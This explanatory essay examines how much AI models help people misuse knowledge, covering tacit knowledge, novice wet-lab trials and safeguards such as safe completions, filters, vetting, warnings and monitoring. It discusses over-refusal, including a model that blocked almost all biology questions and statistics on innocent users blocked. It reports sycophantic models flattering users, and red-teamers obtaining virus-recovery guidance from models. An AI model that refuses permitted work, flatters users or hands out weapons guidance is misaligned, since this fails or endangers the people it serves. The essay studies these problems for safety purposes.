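In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues ran an experiment with 8,221 Americans. Some read real articles from foreign propaganda campaigns, some read articles on the same claims by GPT-3, a model from 2020, and some read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

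For someone who couldn't otherwise write a persuasive article in English, the uplift is therefore up to 19 percentage points. A government that already employs good propagandists would lose about four points of persuasiveness per article by using AI instead. Newer models would probably do better, but the government's main gain may be lower costs, because a model can write hundreds of articles in the time a person takes to write one.

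The participants saw the propaganda because researchers showed it to them, but a real campaign has to compete for attention. Publishing a hundred times as many articles won't bring it a hundred times as many readers.

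## Tacit knowledge and the limits of written instructions

Propaganda only has to be read, but most weapons, repairs and medical treatments require someone with the skill to carry out the instructions. Skilled people usually know more than they write down. Researchers call the rest tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice or demonstration and that is hard to convey in writing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, observing that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, you can recognise a friend in a crowd, but you probably couldn't describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to pick them out.

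If tacit knowledge is a serious barrier, a system that only produces text can give a novice excellent instructions and still not help them much. In the best test so far, novices in a laboratory did about equally badly with and without AI, but the test was too small to rule out a fairly large benefit.

### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how British laboratories learned to build a powerful gas laser after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. He interviewed members of the seven British laboratories he could find. None of them had built the laser using only written sources, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser.

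One thing missing from the papers was the length of a wire, as Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put a heavy component, the capacitor, on the bench and ran a wire up to the laser. That made the wire too long, and the laser wouldn't work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the laser.

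Written sources could also make the job look harder than it was. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to follow them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory succeeded with electrodes filed roughly into shape, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Scientists also left details out of their articles on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article proves you have built something but never gives anyone else enough information to build it. Some later articles were much more detailed. One listed part numbers, but when an American laboratory decided to follow it, the laboratory still began by phoning its authors.

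Those phone calls, like a chatbot's replies, consisted only of words. Most callers had also visited a working laser, so we can't tell how much the calls alone would have achieved. But the calls suggest that somebody who answers questions can convey more than a paper does.

### What a patient adviser could supply

According to *Learning to build the bomb* in Physics Today, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons design, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly and that perhaps nobody can. Whether such knowledge can be put into words matters a lot to someone asking a chatbot for help.

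Nobody had written down the right length for the laser's lead, though one sentence would have been enough. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins gives several reasons for such gaps. Experimenters may keep their tricks to themselves, or journals may have no room for them. An expert may not realise that a newcomer needs to be told something, while the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. Sometimes the expert has never noticed a habit that matters.

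A chatbot could fill many of these gaps. It can draw on manuals, forum posts and several scientific fields at once, and it may work out from basic physics that a long lead would cause trouble. But the user has to mention the lead, and someone who thinks of it as just a wire has no reason to. The patients in the Oxford trial similarly left out important symptoms. A habit that no expert has noticed is also unlikely to appear in any text the chatbot can draw on.

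Other knowledge, such as how a material should look or feel when it is ready, is hard to put into words. Photographs and video can convey some of what people see, so a chatbot that accepts images has an advantage over one that doesn't, but neither chatbot can let the user feel the material.

Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, take practice even when the instructions are complete. A chatbot can suggest what went wrong after each attempt, which might reduce the number of attempts needed, but the learner still has to make them. Learning can be slow even when working beside an expert. A team in Glasgow exchanged visits with Russian physicists in 1998 to learn to measure how a sapphire crystal vibrates, and succeeded only after another visit the following summer.

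*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) similarly concludes that AI assistants may do little for the muscle memory involved in handling laboratory equipment, but could help with undocumented adjustments and with combining knowledge from different fields.

This makes written tests of tacit knowledge hard to interpret. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test about making biological threats, with questions meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the methods. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of an 80th-percentile PhD expert, though none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The results show that models can answer many questions whose answers are hard to find in print, but a test with written answers can't measure knowledge that people are unable to write down.

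### The dispute over weapons

Some scholars think tacit knowledge makes weapons much harder to build than published information suggests. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if nuclear weapons design stopped and the designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

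The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the Soviet bomb as an example. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American design. The Soviet scientists who set out to copy it included some of Europe's best physicists and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

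Missing skills explain only part of that delay, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer than the original American project, although several British scientists had worked on it and must have brought some tacit knowledge home. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

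In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory tested whether newcomers could design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They produced a design but never had to build it, so the experiment is weak evidence about practical skill.

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have made the best-known versions of the argument for biological weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley applies it to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. One of her cases is a Soviet anthrax weapon that one institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory received detailed protocols and samples, but its staff failed until the designers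 came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments.

Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some knowledge is shared across a team and is lost when the team breaks up, so no single person could write it all down. She doubts that novices can use AI to make up for their lack of tacit knowledge, because they can't recognise errors in its instructions or adapt correct instructions to their own equipment.

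These are good reasons to expect failures and delays, but the Soviet factory eventually succeeded. It was also trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, which a small group might not attempt. On the other hand, a small group would have fewer specialists, and hiding from the police would make it harder to learn from others.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the assumption that tacit knowledge protects us. They break technical projects into elements that a language model can put into words, and argue that companies underestimate the danger when they treat those elements as impossible to explain. In conversations with three models from 2024, they obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. An assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center also concludes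 that models can substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience.

The main historical example in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian far-right terrorist who taught himself to make explosives from information on the internet and bombed Oslo in 2011. The paper notes that written instructions weren't enough, because Breivik repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems and choose between alternatives. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skills without a teacher. It doesn't show how many others tried and failed, or whether working with viruses is as easy to learn.

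Part of this dispute is about what "tacit" means. Under one of the RAND paper's definitions, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody can express it, so every useful answer from a chatbot seems to lower the barrier. Ouagrham-Gormley can accept this and still think the remaining barrier is enough to stop most people. To settle the disagreement, researchers have to give novices good advice and see whether they can do the work.

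### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 people in Massachusetts. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, and Vogel sat on the trial's advisory board.

About four in five participants were undergraduates. Half had a background in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials and a virus that can't reproduce by itself.

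The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but their only laboratory training was in safety. They received a goal for each task and had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

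The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so, and five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
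| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The difference in completing all three core tasks was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759).

Models seemed to help people modestly with the steps before completion. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, and a larger share of them reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The step comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so a few good participants can raise many of the 22 figures at once.

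The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that too few people had finished for the main comparison to be informative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

### What the null result rules out

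The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 153 people would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. Success was much rarer than that. If models had truly raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. If they had raised it to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. In percentage points, the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 to a gain of about 7.

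The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices like these several times more likely to finish in eight weeks. It can't rule out that the models doubled their chances, and it is much weaker evidence about experts, organised teams or people with a year to practise.

Completing the tasks was also much easier than making a weapon. The laboratory provided the equipment and materials, the DNA task was simpler than it often is in practice, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to do all this in secret, but might work for longer, get help from other people, and care far more about succeeding than a student paid by the hour.

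The average may also hide differences between participants. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only 2% or 3% of people in each group would have managed both. The actual shares were at least 5.2% and 6.6%, so a small number of capable people seem to have achieved much of the success. The most important question for security is whether models help people like them, and nine such people are far too few to answer it.

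### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%, while the 17 virologists expected 30% and 40%.

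The virologists may have overestimated the novices because they no longer notice how much they themselves know, as the theory of tacit knowledge would predict. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The result only partly refutes these forecasts. The predicted success rate of 27% with models was clearly wrong, so the forecasters misjudged how hard the work is. But the median forecaster also expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial doesn't settle whether they were wrong about how much models help.

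Respondents' median estimate of the chance that people will cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%.

### Why the models didn't help more

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but some barely used them, and four in ten people with access never uploaded an image. Limited use doesn't seem to explain the result, because neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

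Models gave useful step-by-step help with growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the right ones about equally often. Novices can't easily spot such mistakes, as Ouagrham-Gormley warned.

Between weeks two and eight, people with access to AI models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A video shows how an experienced person moves and what the result should look like, which is the kind of knowledge hardest to put into a text reply.

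All the main models in the trial are now old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which would remove one obstacle, but users would still have to practise for themselves.

No comparable laboratory trial with late-2026 models seems to be public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with access to models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast models improve on written tests, so these forecasts could easily be too low.

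Cost is not the main reason for the lack of newer trials. Luca Righetti, who helped run this trial, writes for the evaluation group METR that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four leading models came out during that time. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether faster written tests are accurate, and starting to design trials with experts, which will be harder.

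### The pilot at Los Alamos

A much smaller trial gave a more favourable result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a common task that takes about three days. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

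If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes both groups' results hard to interpret. After a second attempt, four of the five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's final total as three of five, but the successes it describes add up to only two.

The more useful part of the pilot is the researchers' first trials of a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk. They had expected novices to prefer this to text, but people found it distracting and mostly went back to reading. It also kept giving instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, although its answers were often so long that they slowed people down. So video doesn't guarantee better guidance, at least with the systems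 of that time, even though people learn a lot from watching a good demonstration.

Some users may not need practical skill. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) points out that a novice could design an experiment with AI and send it to a commercial laboratory, where trained staff or machines would carry it out. The Active Site result would then be much less reassuring, because it mostly reflects what novices can do with their own hands. The novice would still need a correct design and a laboratory willing to accept the order.

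### The same limit on helpful advice

Tacit knowledge also limits what a chatbot can do for people with good intentions. Collins lists veterinary surgery among the fields where researchers have shown that tacit knowledge matters. To spay a dog, for example, the surgeon has to stretch a ligament by hand to bring the ovary into view, pulling hard enough to stretch it but not so hard that a blood vessel could tear.

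A chatbot can explain the anatomy, test the student the night before and describe the signs of bleeding. It can tell the student to pull firmly, but a student who has never felt the ligament doesn't know how firm that is. A supervisor can guide the student's fingers and say when to stop. Without a supervisor, a correct explanation could do harm by making the student feel ready to operate alone.

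## Safeguards on answers, interfaces and users' checks

The need for practical skill prevents some misuse, and developers deliberately add other safeguards. Some change the answer, some change how the reader sees it or what the reader does before acting, and some help the company notice harm after release. Nearly all of these safeguards also block or discourage something useful, so evaluating one requires weighing its benefit against that loss.

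### Refusals and partial answers

The simplest safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. This works when people state their purpose, but a poisoner, a novelist and a worried parent could ask about a toxin in almost the same words. A model that can only answer fully or refuse will either help the poisoner or turn away the novelist and the parent.

OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 to give the model a third option, which it calls a safe completion. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that depends on what the answer contains more than on what the user seems to want. Each answer receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

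*h* × *s*.

A detailed answer about the toxin that was very helpful (*h* = 1) but clearly dangerous (*s* = 0) would earn nothing. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might earn 0.1. A general account of how the toxin affects the body and what to do after exposure might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which earns 0.6. Training therefore favours the general account. The model should still refuse if the user states an intention to hurt someone.

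To test the method, OpenAI compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. It also compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model trained to refuse. Outside reviewers, who had not seen the company's safety rules, judged answers to 2,000 real requests related to illegal or harmful activities.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
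| Experimental, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The experimental pair, where the main gain was in helpfulness, is better evidence about the method because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Safe completions also seem to make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 biology prompts, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the safe-completion model in the experimental pair did slightly worse than the other on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

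Leaving out detail requires judging which details are dangerous, and a partial answer can look complete to someone who doesn't know what is missing. The more cautious approach in *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### A filter facing rare misuse

Companies also use filters, which are separate and usually smaller models that check questions and replies and block the ones that look dangerous. When misuse is rare, even a very accurate filter blocks more innocent people than people who intend harm.

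Suppose a company receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are malicious. It can set its filter to be strict or lenient:

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious questions blocked | 95% | 80% |
| Share of legitimate questions blocked | 2% | 0.2% |
| Malicious questions missed | 5 | 20 |
| Legitimate questions blocked | about 20,000 | about 2,000 |
| Malicious share of everything blocked | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 26 |

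The strict setting stops 15 more malicious questions but blocks 18,000 more legitimate ones, or 1,200 legitimate questions for each malicious one. It is worth choosing only if answering a malicious question does, on average, more than 1,200 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. That is easy to believe for a question that could help somebody start an epidemic, but much harder for one about mixing painkillers, because a blocked user may be about to take them.

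When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it openly chose to block almost all biology questions at first. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it did so because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked questions went to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users usually still got an answer.

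At the launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions on average triggered Fable 5's safeguards. If the rate were 5% and one session in 10,000 were malicious, at least 499 of every 500 sessions that triggered the safeguards would be innocent.

In August Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and in Anthropic's tests it then sent biology questions to the weaker model about 85% less often. A better filter can reduce both kinds of error, whereas changing the setting reduces one only by increasing the other. Anthropic reported that the new filter still generally blocks dangerous content but didn't say how much it misses, so we can't tell whether it misses more than the old one did.

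Fable 5 still didn't answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design after the update. Much of the knowledge in these fields is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter can't reliably distinguish drug developers from poisoners when both need the same answer.

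### Checking who is asking

A company can avoid this problem by finding out who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical research or defending computer systems can apply for Mythos, which gives them more help with such work.

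Vetting gives a company information about users that their questions don't contain. If one in 10,000 people asking about a virus is malicious, but only one in a million of those who pass the checks is, the company can safely give vetted users fuller answers. Vetting disadvantages legitimate researchers who have no institution to vouch for them or who can't wait for approval. It would also probably not have stopped the biodefence researcher suspected of sending the anthrax letters.

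### Why trusting and malicious readers need different safeguards

Refusals, filters and vetting mostly protect other people from the user, and do much less to protect a user who trusts a wrong answer. Bowen Wan's questions about her epilepsy drug were legitimate, and so was the bromide patient's question about salt. A filter for weapons-related questions would have let them through. A filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many people who needed to know that stopping an epilepsy drug suddenly is dangerous.

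Someone who might trust a wrong answer needs clearer information, with sources, warnings about common mistakes and questions about anything they left out. These safeguards would also help someone planning a poisoning, who wants a correct answer as much as a patient does. Withholding detail hinders the poisoner, but a patient may then have to guess a dose.

Safeguards for trusting readers, such as making them stop and think, work by improving their decisions, so they are useless or worse against someone who intends harm. A pause that might lead a patient to notice an error and change their mind might also help a poisoner find and fix an error in the plan.

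### Warnings, sources and stated uncertainty

Changing how an answer looks is easy and often makes people more cautious, but it rarely makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to solve logic problems from a law school entrance test and estimate how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive ordinary advice, advice with a warning to check it, advice with the uncertain words highlighted, or hints without a direct answer.

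The alternatives reduced overreliance, but people also used less of the good advice. Highlighting had the least effect and made people rate the advice lower. It may also mislead, because it shows how unsure the model was about its next word, not how likely a claim is to be false. Hints made people better at sticking to their own right answers, but took significantly longer to use. Only the warning improved people's ability to tell when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic problems.

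Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a warning makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept either kind. They then accept 10 fewer wrong answers and 90 fewer right ones. The warning helps only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true of advice to stop a medicine, but it probably isn't true of advice about a recipe.

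Companies have nevertheless largely dropped disclaimers from medical answers. In 2025 the Stanford researcher Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported that about 26% of 2022 models' answers to health questions included a disclaimer, compared with under 1% of 2025 models' answers. Dropping them may do little harm, because people soon learn to skip a sentence that appears under every reply. In the UK trial, most participants reported following the advice despite such a warning. But the results from Bo and colleagues suggest that a warning can sometimes help, and it is easy to display.

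A prompt to seek care is more useful than a general disclaimer because it gives the reader something to do. But it is hard to give consistently, as ChatGPT Health's missing crisis line and Wan's conversations showed. Showing the prompt every time would avoid those failures but send many healthy people to hospital.

Explanations and sources help mainly when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Otherwise, an explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing, as the sources did for some dermatology doctors who used CORA.

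### Turning statements into questions

A developer can also change the input a model receives. The UK AI Security Institute found that models are much less sycophantic when a user asks a question than when the user states an opinion. For example, "Is al dente pasta better than soft pasta?" is less likely to get a sycophantic answer than "Al dente pasta is better than soft pasta."

For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 questions on debatable subjects and turned each into ten statements that varied in how certain the user sounded and whose opinion they expressed. They gave all 440 versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions, but their replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the researchers' scale. The more certain the user sounded, the more the models agreed.

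The researchers then tested three remedies. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered its score by 0.62 on the scale of their statistical model. Telling it to turn the statement into a question before answering lowered the score by 0.97. The score fell most, by 1.68, when a separate model rewrote the statement as a question and the answering model saw only that question.

Users can easily apply this remedy themselves. But the graders in the experiment were two of the three AI models being tested. Dubois and colleagues measured agreement and flattery in single replies about questions with no clear answer, so their results don't show that people make better decisions. Rewriting a message could also remove something important. If someone writes that they are sure their tablets are poisoning them, their certainty may be the most worrying part.

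Users may not welcome less sycophantic chatbots either. The *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues warned that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement" (O'Brien, 2026, *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*). Cheng suggests that developers could tell a chatbot to challenge people more, for example by beginning a reply with "Wait a minute", but a company that did this might lose users to a more agreeable rival.

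### Making people think before they accept

A designer can make users think before they accept an answer, instead of giving them more information. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the experiment that introduced their use with AI advice. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong.

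Some people had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Together, these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, with or without a confidence score. But they still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

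People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped people who don't. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction will therefore tend to reject the most effective safeguards, and the ones it keeps may be least helpful to the users least inclined to check answers.

The benefit doesn't extend to every setting. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence on people's judgments. It also notes that nobody seems to have tested such designs against manipulation in long conversations, which is where Wan's case went wrong.

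How well users check an AI's work also depends on what they are asked to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful. Asking both was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse.

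If each of the roughly 700 million daily requests to ChatGPT for practical guidance came with a 30-second pause, users would spend nearly six million hours a day waiting. It makes more sense to reserve pauses for answers that could do serious harm, provided the system can identify them.

*Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to show advice. The method estimates how often people get a type of case wrong without advice, then subtracts how often they get it wrong with advice. If the error rates are 20% without advice and 12% with it, showing the advice helps, but if they are 5% and 9%, the system should withhold it.

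On standard datasets, this rule beat both always showing the advice and never showing it. In two experiments with people, it did better in one task than letting participants choose whether to see the advice, and about as well in the other. People may have followed the advice less when they hadn't asked for it. The method needs records of how people handle similar cases with and without advice. A hospital could collect these for X-rays, but a chatbot company would struggle to collect them for marriage problems.

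### Training and second opinions

Training takes time once instead of slowing every decision, but it seems to work less well. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that prompting doctors to think as they make a decision improves their diagnoses more than a course on bias does. In the Pakistani trial, deliberate errors misled doctors who had been trained to evaluate AI.

A second human opinion helps most if the second person hasn't seen the AI's answer. In the CORA experiment, doctors who were right at first gave up their answer in 35% of the cases where the AI was wrong. If two such doctors decided independently, and either could block the AI's answer, both would accept a wrong answer only about 12% of the time.

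The same rule would waste more good advice. Doctors who were wrong at first rejected CORA's right answer 36% of the time, so if two such doctors decided independently, at least one would reject it 59% of the time. A hospital would also have to pay for twice as many doctors' hours. In practice the doctors' decisions would not be independent, particularly if both saw the same persuasive source, so the real reduction in errors would be smaller.

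### Patterns across conversations

Some dangers are visible only across many messages. The strict filter described earlier flags 2% of legitimate questions and 95% of malicious ones. If a company investigated anyone with at least five flags in 20 questions, and the flags were independent, it would investigate about one legitimate user in 26,000 and practically every malicious one.

A user's flags are not independent. A virologist routinely asks about viruses and would trigger an investigation in the first week. Monitoring therefore works best together with vetting, so that the company knows when a user has a good reason to ask.

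Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the stored data helps Anthropic detect misuse spread over several requests and reduce false alarms. Storing the data also gives users less privacy. Anthropic plans to let some customers run the automated checks on data stored in their own systems, which would reduce the loss of privacy for companies but not for individuals who ask about their health.

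Monitoring could also protect trusting users if companies looked for different patterns and responded differently. A system that read Wan's messages together could have detected how often she worried about reducing her medication, which no single message shows. It should then have urged her to call her doctor, rather than refusing to answer further, as it should with a would-be poisoner.

### Trials before release and reports afterwards

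Bean and colleagues recommend trials with real users before release, which can reveal common problems. If 0.96% of users receive a potentially harmful reply, a trial with about 310 people has a 95% chance of including at least one such user. If the rate is one in 10,000, the trial needs about 30,000 people for the same chance.

A trial also has to measure how a model affects users' decisions. OpenAI checked whether users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before releasing it. If it had measured what they decided to do after talking to the model, it might have had a reason to wait.

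People will mostly discover rarer harms after release, so somebody has to collect reports of them. Britain's Yellow Card scheme for medicines is a useful model. Patients and doctors can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it, and a few similar reports can prompt an investigation long before anybody could win a lawsuit.

Chatbots have no equivalent scheme with the same reach. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but it mainly concerns catastrophic risks, stolen models and loss of control, so it would probably not cover a death like Wan's. A scheme for chatbots would also need to collect the conversation, with the user's consent, because without the conversation, as in the bromide case, nobody can tell which answer needs fixing.
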